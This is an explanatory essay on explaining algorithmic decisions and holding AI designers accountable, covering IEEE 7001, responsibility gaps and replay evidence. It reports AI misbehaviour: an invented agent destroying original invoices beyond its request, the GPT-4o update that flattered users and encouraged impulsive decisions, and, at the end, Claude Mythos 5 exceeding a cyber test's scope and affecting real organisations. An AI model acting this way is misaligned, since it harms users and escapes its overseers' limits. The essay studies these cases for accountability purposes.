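# Explaining algorithmic decisions: designer accountability, accident records and explanations on request

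## Who asks why a machine decided as it did

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person, or about how to act in the world, that a computer system makes wholly or largely on its own. Lenders use such systems to accept or refuse borrowers, employers use them to sift job applications, and delivery robots and driverless cars depend on them constantly. When such a decision harms somebody or turns somebody away, people want to know why. Research on how to answer them is mostly called transparency or explainable AI, and a good part of it concerns methods for looking inside the software. A more basic difficulty is that people who ask "why?" are making several different requests, and they often can't use each other's answers.

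### Two cases

In one invented case, a pedestrian steps out of a shop doorway into the path of a delivery robot, which brakes too late, knocks her down and breaks her wrist. In another, a man applies online for a loan. A scoring model (a program that uses the facts in an application to calculate a number estimating how likely the borrower is to repay) puts him below the lender's cut-off, and he is refused within seconds without any employee reading his application.

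A safety regulator examining the robot's accident will ask why the company considered the robot fit to share a pavement with people, what tests it ran and what it knew of earlier near misses. The regulator is holding the designer to account, so the company must defend its conduct and may be penalised if its defence is poor. An accident investigator has the narrower job of reconstructing the sequence of events: what the cameras picked up, whether the software classed the shape in the doorway as a person, and when the command to brake went out. The pedestrian wants to know why the robot hit her, in words she can follow, and quite possibly whether she has a claim.

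Questions about a refused loan fall into the same groups, though it is less obvious who the investigator is. A regulator asks why the lender relies on this model and these inputs, and whether the model turns away some groups of people without good reason. An auditor who suspects a fault asks what happened in this particular case, for instance whether the model received the right person's credit file. The applicant asks what counted against him, whether it is true, and what he could do about it.

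An applicant who receives the full log of his case is probably no better off. A log is a time-stamped record of inputs, internal states and outputs that a system makes automatically as it runs, and for a scoring model it might come to pages of intermediate numbers. The auditor needs that detail. In the robot case, "it did not recognise you in time" may be a decent answer for the pedestrian, but the investigator knew almost as much before she started. She needs to know whether the cause was a dirty lens, a misclassified shape or a slow processor, because each needs a different repair. Even a perfect log and a clear sentence together would not settle the regulator's question, which is whether the company should have put the robot on the street at all.

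*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes the staff who relay a decision, the people it affects and the auditors who oversee the system, and advises that each may need a different level of detail. Those who need the same level of detail may still need different information, as a regulator and an investigator might both want a great deal of detail about different things. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), which deals with automated driving, distinguishes uses by the type of evidence they require. Monitoring a car on the road requires warning signals in real time, whereas investigating an incident requires an attribution of fault afterwards.

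The roles overlap. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) considers a failure to yield and notes that investigators may need information about design decisions, such as a choice to include or modify certain training data, to judge whether a bias contributed. An investigator who examines such a choice is doing work close to a regulator's, but she is still trying to find a cause rather than judge the choice itself, as a regulator would.

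People don't ask why a machine made a decision until they know that a machine made it. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on engineering with machine learning, reports a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami in which 62 percent of Facebook users were unaware that the site selected what appeared in their feeds. When friends' posts went missing, these users often supposed that the friends had chosen to exclude them, and so looked to their friends rather than to Facebook for an explanation.

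### Interpretability, explanation and justification

Interpretability, explanation and justification mean different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a system produced a given output. An explanation is a statement of why the system produced it. A justification is a statement of why the output, or the choice to build or use the system, was acceptable.

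Suppose the lender's scoring model is a short table that adds points for a steady job and subtracts points for each missed payment. Anyone with the table can work out the result by hand, so the model is highly interpretable. But if the lender keeps the table to itself, the applicant still has no explanation. If the lender tells him that missed payments brought his score below the cut-off, he has an explanation, and it is true if those payments did lower his score that far. He may reply that he missed the payments during a long illness and ask why they should count. He is then asking for a justification. The lender might answer that borrowers with such a history default more often, that it has checked that this pattern still holds, and that the law permits using it.

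A decision can be explained without being justified. A lender that marks people down for their postcode can honestly explain a refusal but have no acceptable justification for it, in which case the explanation is the best evidence against the lender. Lenders could argue that the reverse also happens. A model that nobody can read might make fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaced, which is some justification for using it, even if the lender cannot explain any of its refusals. *Transparency and Accountability* suggests that people who want to appeal need explanations, "or at least justifications". An explanation seems more useful to the loan applicant, who has to know that missed payments counted against him before he can show that they belong to another man with the same name.

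In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt warns that the field does not yet have broadly agreed definitions, and offers a scheme that happens to match the people asking fairly well. Interpretability covers how a model works and how it produced a specific output. Transparency covers how people designed, tested and governed the system, which is mostly the regulator's concern. Traceability covers the information somebody needs to investigate the system's behaviour. It arguably comes first in time, because nobody can compute an explanation afterwards if the system did not record the right data as it ran. The applicant may therefore depend on the lender having kept a log, even though he has no use for one himself.

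### Why there is often no rule to point to

Decisions made by older software were fairly easy to explain. A programmer wrote a line such as "refuse anyone whose debts exceed their yearly income", and the lender could point to it. A learned system's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. To build a learned scoring model, engineers start with a formula containing a great many adjustable numbers. They run past applications through it and compare each score with what the borrower went on to do. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers to bring the scores slightly closer to those outcomes, and repeats this until the improvement slows.

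The trained model is a formula with its numbers filled in. The engineers wrote the formula and the procedure for adjusting its numbers, but nobody wrote the criterion for refusing a loan. That criterion is spread over all the numbers. The effect of one input can also depend on the others, so a recent change of job might lower one applicant's score and raise another's. According to Mittelstadt, the internal state of a trained model can consist of millions of features in a web of dependent behaviours.

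Mittelstadt also notes that a model can be a "black box" for two reasons: its workings may be unknown or inaccessible to the observer, or they may be known but too complex to understand. Publishing the model solves only the problem of secrecy. A lender could publish every number in its model, and a refused applicant and most of the lender's own engineers would still not understand the refusal. Some learned systems are easy to understand, however. Engineers can also use training data to set the points in a short table like the one above, which anybody can read.

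The delivery robot's object detector has the same problem, since nobody wrote down what a person in a doorway looks like. The robot is also harder to explain because it is an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, through software tools or a body. A language model that books travel or edits files is an agent too. The scoring model isn't, since it only returns a number for the lender's other software to act on. An agent's behaviour is a chain of many small decisions, and the one that matters may come well before the harm. For example, the robot may have been too close to the shop fronts because of a route it picked at the previous corner. Explaining why it hit her would then require explaining more than a single output.

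### A standard with a ladder for each group

IEEE 7001-2021, the "Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems", is an attempt to set engineering requirements that reflect who is asking for an explanation. IEEE (2022), the international professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, approved it in December 2021 and published it in March 2022. The roboticist Alan Winfield, who chaired the working group, had described the main idea earlier on his blog. In *the infrastructure of life 2*, Winfield (2017) wrote that a user should be able to ask a robot "why did you just do that?" and get an intelligible reply, while accident investigators would need data logs from something like an aircraft's flight recorder. He thought it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without such a recorder.

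The draft standard IEEE P7001 applies to physical systems such as vehicles and care robots, and to software such as chatbots and medical recommenders. IEEE states its general principle as follows: it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the thinking behind the draft in *IEEE P7001*. They name five groups, each with its own transparency scale from 0 to 5: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. No instrument can measure transparency the way one can measure energy consumption, so the working group defined each level as a property that an assessor can find to be present or absent.

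The table gives the scales for users and accident investigators. The wording for users follows the August 2021 draft, reproduced by Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) in *Mind The Gap*. They found no significant change relevant to their work between that draft and the published standard. The bracketed examples and the whole investigators' column come from Winfield and colleagues, who abbreviated the draft's levels and gave them for robots only.

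| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | None |
| 1 | Accessible information on general principles of operation, with scenarios (a user manual) | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | Interactive training material (a visualisation or simulation) | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
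| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the most recent activity ("why did you just do that?") | As level 2, in an existing open or industry format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation ("what would you do if … ?") | As level 3, with the reasons for the high-level decisions added |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | As level 4, with tools that help investigators visualise the log |

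User level 3 is an explanation on request, given when a person asks about something that has happened. Level 4 answers hypothetical questions, as when the owner of a care robot asks what it would do if she fell. The manual and training material at levels 1 and 2 exist before anything goes wrong, so they can't explain a particular event.

The investigators' levels are cumulative but the users' levels are not, so a designer may offer users a simulation instead of a manual. The groups are also independent, and a system complies with the standard once it reaches level 1 for any one of them, so a robot with a user manual but no recorder complies. Winfield and colleagues accept that a bare claim of compliance would mislead, and want assessors to report the level for each group separately. The levels a system should reach depend on an assessment of its ethical risks. For a fictional hospital cleaning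 robot, they settle on levels 1 and 2 for users and level 3 for investigators, partly because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. By that reasoning, the delivery robot should probably have to reach higher levels, because it uses a learned detector and travels among strangers on the pavement.

One of the standard's example scenarios concerns a credit-scoring system, counts the loan applicants as users, and recommends levels 1 to 3 for them. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them. Eleven of the interviewees considered the loan scenario, each with one of those three levels, and all of them found the level incomplete, unrealistic or unsuited to the situation. A product manager in finance said that a refused applicant needs to know what to do next. A software engineer, looking at level 1, imagined a malicious colleague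 who follows the text to the letter but picks the most offensive of three or four reasons for a refusal. The sample is small, largely French and made up of builders, so it is weak evidence about what borrowers need. The engineer's worry doesn't depend on the sample, though, and it is more serious at level 3, where "a brief explanation" leaves open which of several true reasons the applicant gets.

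The pedestrian is harder to place. She fits most naturally in the group for the general public and bystanders. Winfield and colleagues describe levels for this group that begin with a system identifying itself as a machine and go on to warnings and information about the data it collects. None of these lets her ask why the system hit her. The standard's definition of a user includes people who have "only a brief interaction" with a system, which arguably covers someone it knocks over, but a collision is an odd basis for a right to an explanation.

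Between level 2 and level 4, investigators go from learning what happened to learning why. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* argues for this using the example of driverless cars, whose simple event recorders showed what went wrong but not why. The standard leaves much of the practical work to others. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) objects that it does not specify the structure of the data for each event, and Winfield and colleagues themselves say that the draft describes the recorder only in very generic terms. In 2021 there was no log format for robots in general that a designer could follow at level 3. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) offered a first draft of a format for a device or software module that securely records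 a social robot's sensor data, actuator data and control decisions.

Level 4 is harder because it requires the robot to log its reasons. If engineers wrote the controller by hand, the program can record which rule applied. A learned system has no such rule, so the designer must generate an explanation by some other method and then store it. The working group raised a similar concern when it debated whether a plain log is enough or needs added context. Context makes a record easier to understand, but it is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors or bias. An investigator reading a level 4 log would have to work out which entries are evidence and which are interpretation.

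## What it means for a designer to be accountable

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by the political scientist Mark Bovens, who thought the word had come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and wanted a meaning narrow enough to check against the facts. He was writing about the European Union, but the definition also suits companies. When a regulator asks a company why it put its robot on the street, the company owes the account and is what Bovens calls the actor, while the regulator receives it and is the forum. The regulator needs some means of getting a justification, because the company might prefer not to give one.

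A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a boss or a journalist. The actor's duty may be legal or informal, and the consequences range from fines to a ruined reputation. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but still gets people redress. Someone other than the forum may impose the consequences, and they need not follow in every case, but they have to be possible, or the actor is only volunteering information.

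In writing about software, the actor is usually "the designer", which mostly means the company that develops a system rather than an individual engineer. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that people harmed by someone's blameworthy action nearly always belong in the forum, with the power to demand explanations. That would give an injured pedestrian much more than IEEE's transparency standard does.

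### What accountability is not

Being accountable for harm is different from having caused it. Suppose a warehouse worker loaded the delivery robot thirty seconds late. If he had been on time, the robot would have passed the shop before the pedestrian stepped out. His delay is part of the cause, but nobody would hold him accountable. The regulator would instead summon the company's head of safety, even if she joined after the robot went into service and did nothing to cause the accident. Cooper and colleagues allow for this, since they hold that an actor can be accountable because of a position in a hierarchy or an ability to explain.

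Blame is also different from accountability. Cooper and colleagues follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that people are to blame for a harm when their own faulty action caused it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a developer who builds the least biased hiring system possible, which still treats a few applicants unfairly. The developer has arguably done nothing wrong, but a regulator can still ask what the developer tested and why the remaining errors fall on those applicants, and may be satisfied with the answers. Conversely, an engineer who hides a report of a near miss in a country with no regulator is to blame but accountable to nobody.

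The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often confuse responsibility with liability. The robot company could pay the pedestrian's medical bills, add a generous sum and have her sign a confidentiality agreement, without telling her or anyone else who uses that pavement why the robot hit her. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) reports that some makers of self-driving cars have promised to accept responsibility for any accident their cars cause. Such a promise may settle who pays without obliging the maker to answer questions about the accident.

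Publishing information is the hardest of these to distinguish from accountability. Bovens considers openness necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because no particular person or group has to examine what an organisation publishes. Yet he counts journalists as a possible forum and bad publicity as a possible consequence. A language model's developer might post two hundred pages of safety test results, in which reporters find something odd. The results become part of an account if the company feels bound to answer the reporters' questions, but not if it can ignore them without consequence.

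### Four barriers, from model maker to user

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and named four barriers to it: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. In 2022 Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, applied these barriers to machine-learning systems. Today's AI agents often depend on a longer chain of companies than software did in 1996.

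Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to delete duplicate invoices from her firm's archive, and it deletes a year of originals. The model maker trained the underlying language model. The application builder, a different company, wrote the agent's standing instructions and gave it a tool for deleting files. The deployer, the bookkeeper's employer, connected the agent to the only copy of the archive. The bookkeeper is the user.

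The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding who is to blame when many people contributed to a result. The model maker says it never meant the model to delete files unsupervised. The builder says it told the model to ask first, the employer says it bought a finished product, and the bookkeeper says she asked only for duplicates. All of this may be true. Cooper and colleagues add that the problem recurs within each link of this chain, because developers assemble models from datasets, toolkits and pre-trained parts that other people made for general purposes. They still regard tracing a harm through the chain as a technical problem that people can work on. AIhub is more pessimistic about agents, arguing that the usual way of finding fault assumes human actors, decisions made in sequence and causes that someone can identify afterwards. That seems too pessimistic in the invoice case,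 since a decent log would show whether the instruction to ask first reached the model.

Nissenbaum complained that developers spoke of "bugs" as natural hazards, for which no one could be at fault. That excuse is more plausible for learned systems, because even a good model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is right 94 percent of the time, whose developers can describe every tumour it misses as expected. But once better debugging tools exist, an error that used to be unavoidable becomes negligence. Developers should also plan for the errors they expect. If an agent's builder knew that language models sometimes skip an instruction, the builder has to explain why the agent could delete files permanently instead of moving them to a recycle bin.

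An employer may tell its clients that "the AI deleted the files", which makes the computer a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Companies can also use mathematics as a scapegoat. When critics found bias in Northpointe's risk-assessment tool, the company replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one by which its tool showed no bias. A developer can also alternate between excuses, as Cooper and colleagues observe. If a model misses a tumour, the developer may cite the overall error rate, call the miss a bug if patients reject that explanation, and say the model is performing to specification if they reject that too.

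Ownership without liability means that companies claim strong rights over their software while their licence terms disclaim responsibility for what it does. The model maker in the example can treat its test results as trade secrets, so the builder and the employer cannot check what they are relying on, and the loss stays with the employer. Cooper and colleagues note a newer variation in which the maker blames the user for misusing the product, citing crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

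They also think people can weaken the barriers, and cite research on algorithmic fairness as proof. Computer scientists could have dismissed discrimination as a bug or as an inherent property of learning from data, but they tried to correct it. This is encouraging evidence about what researchers chose to study, but it does not show that companies answer to anybody.

### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum's barriers hide people who are responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the more radical claim that with some machines there is nobody to find. A responsibility gap is a harm for which, on this view, it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible, because nobody could foresee or control what a learned system did. The argument runs roughly as follows:

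1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently in light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The operating manual says what the machine will do, so the operator answers for using it and the manufacturer answers if it departs from the manual.
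3. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible, and there is no one else.

Matthias illustrates the ordinary case with a candle. If it burns a house down, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. His best-known example of a learning machine is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great expense. The lift learns by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works, not a defect in how it was built. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, which leaves society with the responsibility gap.

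The claim that nobody can predict or control the machine is overstated. Many learned systems finish learning before they are sold, so their makers can test the finished product. Matthias would reply that a neural network contains no readable list of what it has learned, so testing can miss things. That is true, but a designer rarely needs to foresee the particular event. Even without predicting this executive's wait, the lift's maker could easily have predicted that a lift that experiments will sometimes keep people waiting. It could then have added a fixed rule that no call goes unanswered for more than five minutes.

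Another of Matthias's cases supports the same point. A system for diagnosing lung cancer gives false alarms because its programmer tuned it to avoid missing real tumours. Matthias concludes that the programmer isn't responsible for a false alarm, because the programmer made the best choice available. But the programmer foresaw this kind of error and chose it for a reason, and an accountable designer gives that reason to a patient or a regulator.

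A designer also chooses whether to release a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Lima and colleagues report Deborah Johnson's argument that responsibility gaps come from decisions like this one rather than from the technology. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer alternative, but for the regulator it is the main issue. Baum and colleagues offer a better defence of the claim that such gaps exist. They argue that tracing blame to the developer often fails because there may be too many contributors to separate their roles, and the particular fault may have been unforeseeable even after thorough testing. The system may also have been the best anyone could make, so the decision to release it may have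 been reasonable.

These reasons not to blame a developer don't excuse the developer from having to answer. Matthias himself gives responsibility two meanings. A responsible person either ought to be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or is a fitting target for reactions such as resentment and praise. Control seems necessary for resentment to be fair, but it is much less obvious that a company must have controlled an event before anyone may ask what it intended and believed. Adams (2014) goes further in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, arguing that fault is only one way to become responsible for a bad outcome.

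Answers may not be enough for everyone. Baum and colleagues compare April, a Black woman whom a biased hiring system rejects, with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. If nobody is to blame for April's rejection, she is in the same moral position as Berta, which seems wrong because many people set up and used the system that harmed her. Baum and colleagues think April should be able to resent someone and demand an apology. The pedestrian with the broken wrist might settle for an honest answer and payment of her costs, but someone who has suffered discrimination might reasonably want more, so this part of the gap is harder to close.

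Compensation is easier, because under strict liability the law can make a defendant pay for an injury it caused, whether or not it did anything wrong. This is an obvious exception to Matthias's conclusion, which covers both moral responsibility and legal liability. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for harms with many contributors because it moves the cost of bad luck from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. A victim may still struggle to prove a defect if the maker holds the records.

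AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* notes that lifts had human operators about a century ago, and that nobody claimed there was a responsibility gap when automatic lifts replaced them. The manufacturer became responsible for faulty design, the building's owner for poor maintenance, and the passenger for misuse. The example shows that people can reassign responsibility when a job passes to a machine, but it doesn't answer Matthias's point about learning, because those lifts followed fixed instructions.

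### When the law wants an explanation

A drawback of strict liability is that a case can end without anyone explaining the decision, because the defendant's reasons are irrelevant to whether it must pay, as Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017) explain in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. Writing for a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard, they looked at when American law does require people to explain a decision, and found three conditions that usually hold: the decision affected someone other than the person who made it; knowing whether it was mistaken would be useful, for instance in awarding compensation; and there is some reason to suspect a mistake, such as an improper input, a nonsensical result (a car swerves off an empty road), or a decision-maker with something to gain.

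The conditions trade off against one another, so a serious injury may justify requiring an explanation even when suspicion is fairly weak. History and policy also affect who must explain a decision. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can make a jury explain its verdict, partly for fear that jurors would favour popular decisions over correct ones.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz think a useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the result, and why two similar cases came out differently. An examiner can often answer these by changing the inputs and watching the output, without inspecting the software or exposing trade secrets. Doshi-Velez and Kortz therefore recommend holding AI systems, for now, to the standard the law already applies to people. In practice, a doctor sued by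 a patient can usually explain the diagnosis from memory, whereas engineers have to decide in advance what a system will store.

They also discuss substitutes for explanation. A good safety record can justify using an automatic landing system, but it can't show who was at fault for a particular bad landing. Mathematical proof is stronger where it is available, as in encryption, but it needs precisely specified conditions, which real settings seldom provide.

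A designer has to account for more than the system's decision. Suppose an examiner changes only the applicant's race and the lending model's answer changes. Doshi-Velez and Kortz say this result can be legally sufficient, and that the company may investigate for itself whether bad data or a bad algorithm caused it. A regulator who wants the designer to account for its conduct would start by asking about that cause.

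### Where the blame goes instead

Even where a forum exists, it may question the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents and their press coverage, and found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operator, who often had little control. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

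One of the accidents was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and other readings misled the operators, so they shut off pumps that would have helped. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but points out that managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and that other people had designed the control room. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The person facing possible criminal charges soon afterwards was the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. A handful of famous accidents can't show how often this happens, but they do show how an investigation that stops at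 the operator fails to hold the designer accountable.

Lima and colleagues worry that explanations could lead people to blame the system itself or the person affected by its decision. People blame others partly for acting on bad reasons, so a system whose decisions come with reasons may seem to deserve blame. If a lender tells an applicant that he would have got the loan with £3,000 less debt, it can look like his own fault if he is refused again, even if he had no realistic way to pay off that much. The company chooses which explanations to give, so it could encourage either impression on purpose. Lima and colleagues want firm regulation of designers, and prefer models that people can understand from the start to models that produce an explanation afterwards.

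The evidence for this is indirect. The paper cites experiments in which people blamed automated systems for harm. In one, they blamed algorithms that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. The paper infers from research on blame that explanations would add to this effect, but does not test it. People can also blame a machine more without blaming its maker less. The worry about the loan applicant is more convincing, because the company can use his supposed control as an argument against him.

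Baum and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, though about explanations for the person who oversees the system. In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager, follows a system's recommendation to reject April. The system is officially accredited, and Herbert has no reason to suspect bias. He knows he is rejecting her but cannot know that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't morally responsible for the discrimination. If the system's explanation instead shows that it gave great weight to her university, hobbies and postcode, he may notice that the university is a historically Black one and the neighbourhood mostly Black. If he still rejects her, he can no longer say that he couldn't have known he was discriminating.

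The case for explanations is stronger still when a recommendation conflicts with the overseer's own judgment. Herbert puts April in his top three, but the system doesn't. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without its reasons, he can't tell which, so following or overruling it would be arbitrary. Recommendations are of little use if overseers can use them only when they already agree.

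This is a good argument for giving overseers reasons, provided the reasons are the real ones. But it makes Herbert responsible, not the designer, and only if he has the time and authority to act on what he reads. Baum and colleagues accept that some decisions, such as those of a self-driving car in an emergency, must be made too quickly for the system to explain itself and hand over to a person. Herbert would have a similar problem if his employer allowed him forty seconds per application. The reasons on his screen would make him look responsible, but he would have little chance to act on them, so he would still be in Elish's crumple zone.

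### A test for the designer

These arguments suggest a test. A designer has accounted for a behaviour when:

1. it has answered to an identified forum that can ask further questions, and that can attach consequences to the answers or get another body to do so;
2. it has said what the system did and, as far as it can tell, why, and has admitted what it doesn't know;
3. it has said what it knew or could have found out about behaviour of that kind before release, and which of its own choices made the behaviour more or less likely;
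4. it has given reasons for thinking those choices acceptable, which the forum is free to reject;
5. wherever it points to a builder, operator or user, it has shown that they had the information, time and power to prevent the harm.

A designer can account for a decision and still be penalized for it. The robot company might tell the regulator that it knew from trials that its detector misses about one in 200 partly hidden people, that it therefore limited the robot to walking pace, and that it never tested doorways. If the trial records support this, the company has accounted for the collision, even if it can't say why the detector missed this particular woman. The regulator may well still fine it for neglecting doorways. If the company had said only that the detector is 99.5 percent accurate and that one miss was within the expected range, it would have described the system but left out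 its own decision to release it.

The model maker in the invoice case might say that the application builder should have added a safeguard. The maker would then have to show that the builder knew the model sometimes acts without asking first, even when instructed to ask. A warning buried in the terms of service that outputs may be unreliable would probably not be enough.

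## What a designer can show about a learned system's behaviour

When a regulator asks why a learned system did something, the designer can't point to a rule or recall a reason, so it has to bring evidence, which might be of four kinds. It can say what it intended the system to do. It can disclose the training history, including the data, the rewards and the changes between versions. It can report how the system behaved in tests before release and in replays after a failure. It can also report what researchers found when they examined the system's internal mechanisms. A designer with plenty of one kind of evidence may be tempted to substitute it for the others, so the regulator needs to know what each kind can establish.

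### Intentions and training history

A regulator can use a statement of intended behaviour to decide what counts as a fault. If the robot company's requirements include stopping for anyone within two metres, hitting the pedestrian was a fault. If they allow the robot to pass close to doorways to save time, it may have done what the company intended, and the company has to defend the requirement. Developers of language models write long statements of this kind, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution.

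A statement of intent can't show that training achieved what it describes. Anthropic addressed this for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. In a passage reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic judged that the model's character closely followed the constitution in typical conversations, though designers usually have to explain behaviour in other situations. Anthropic still thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released (alignment is whether a model reliably acts as intended).

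The training history can help explain how the system came to behave as it does, and which of the designer's choices may have contributed. Much of a language model's training works by reward: the model produces answers, a grading process scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The choice of grading process can therefore lead to behaviour that nobody wanted. Version records also let an investigator date a change. If last week's version of an agent asked before deleting files and this week's doesn't, the cause is probably something that changed in between. Usually several things changed, and to separate their effects the designer would have to retrain the model with one change left out, which is expensive for a large model.

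The history can also reveal plain mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, lists several, including direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. A regulator should hear about such a mistake, but the history shows only that it happened. Somebody would still have to connect it to a particular failure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

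In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) relied mostly on training history to explain what it thought had gone wrong with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the new version flattered people. The updated model also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

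The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better use of the model's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

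This could happen as in the following example, which uses invented numbers. The main reward scores a frank answer 20 points above a flattering one. One change moves the balance 15 points towards flattery, and another moves it 10. With either change alone, the frank answer still wins, by 5 points or by 10, so an engineer who tested each change separately would approve both. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 5 points, and training begins to push the model towards flattery.

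OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". To confirm that they did, the company would have had to train and compare versions with different combinations of the three changes, of which there are eight, counting the one with none. OpenAI reported no such comparison, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

OpenAI explained its own conduct more convincingly. It had already instructed the model, in its Model Spec, not to be sycophantic, yet none of the tests it used to decide whether to release an update measured sycophancy. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision. In terms of the last section's test,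 the company said what it could have found out before release and which of its choices mattered, though it couldn't fully say why the model changed.

### Replay as an experiment

Behavioural evidence shows what a system does in the situations somebody has tried. Tests before release cover only situations the designer thought of. After an accident, investigators can replay a situation nobody thought of by running the same system again on the recorded inputs, often changing one thing to see whether the behaviour changes too.

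Language models choose their words partly at random, so the agent that deleted a year of original invoices might, given the same inputs, delete them on one run and ask permission on the next. A single rerun shows very little, so investigators have to compare rates. Suppose the builder's standing instructions included the sentence "Finish the task without troubling the user." The investigators run the agent 100 times on a copy of the archive, and it deletes originals in 40 runs. They remove that sentence and run the agent another 100 times, and it deletes originals in 20.

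The difference is 20 percentage points, some of which could be luck. The standard error, a measure of how much such a difference varies by chance, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 0.063,

or 6.3 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, which gives about 8 to 32 points. Zero is well outside that range. Since the investigators changed nothing else, they have good evidence that the sentence makes deletion more likely in this situation, though they can't say whether its effect is modest or large.

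The agent still deleted originals in 20 of 100 runs without the sentence, so the sentence isn't the only cause of the failure. Taking the figures at face value, at most 20 of the 40 runs that went wrong with the sentence would have gone wrong without it. The sentence therefore made the difference in at least half of those 40 runs, but nobody can tell whether it did in the bookkeeper's run.

The investigators could also be wrong about why the sentence matters. Removing it also shortens the instructions and brings other sentences closer together, so they should try replacing it with a harmless sentence of the same length. They should also report how many sentences they tested. If they test 20 sentences that have no effect, on average one will seem to have an effect, and a designer could mislead readers by truthfully reporting only that one.

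The replay doesn't explain why the model's training led it to react to the sentence this way, or settle who should answer for it. The builder wrote the sentence, but the model maker supplied a model that can treat a request for quiet as permission to destroy records. This work is possible only if somebody kept the exact instructions, the model version and everything the agent's tools returned.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

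In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

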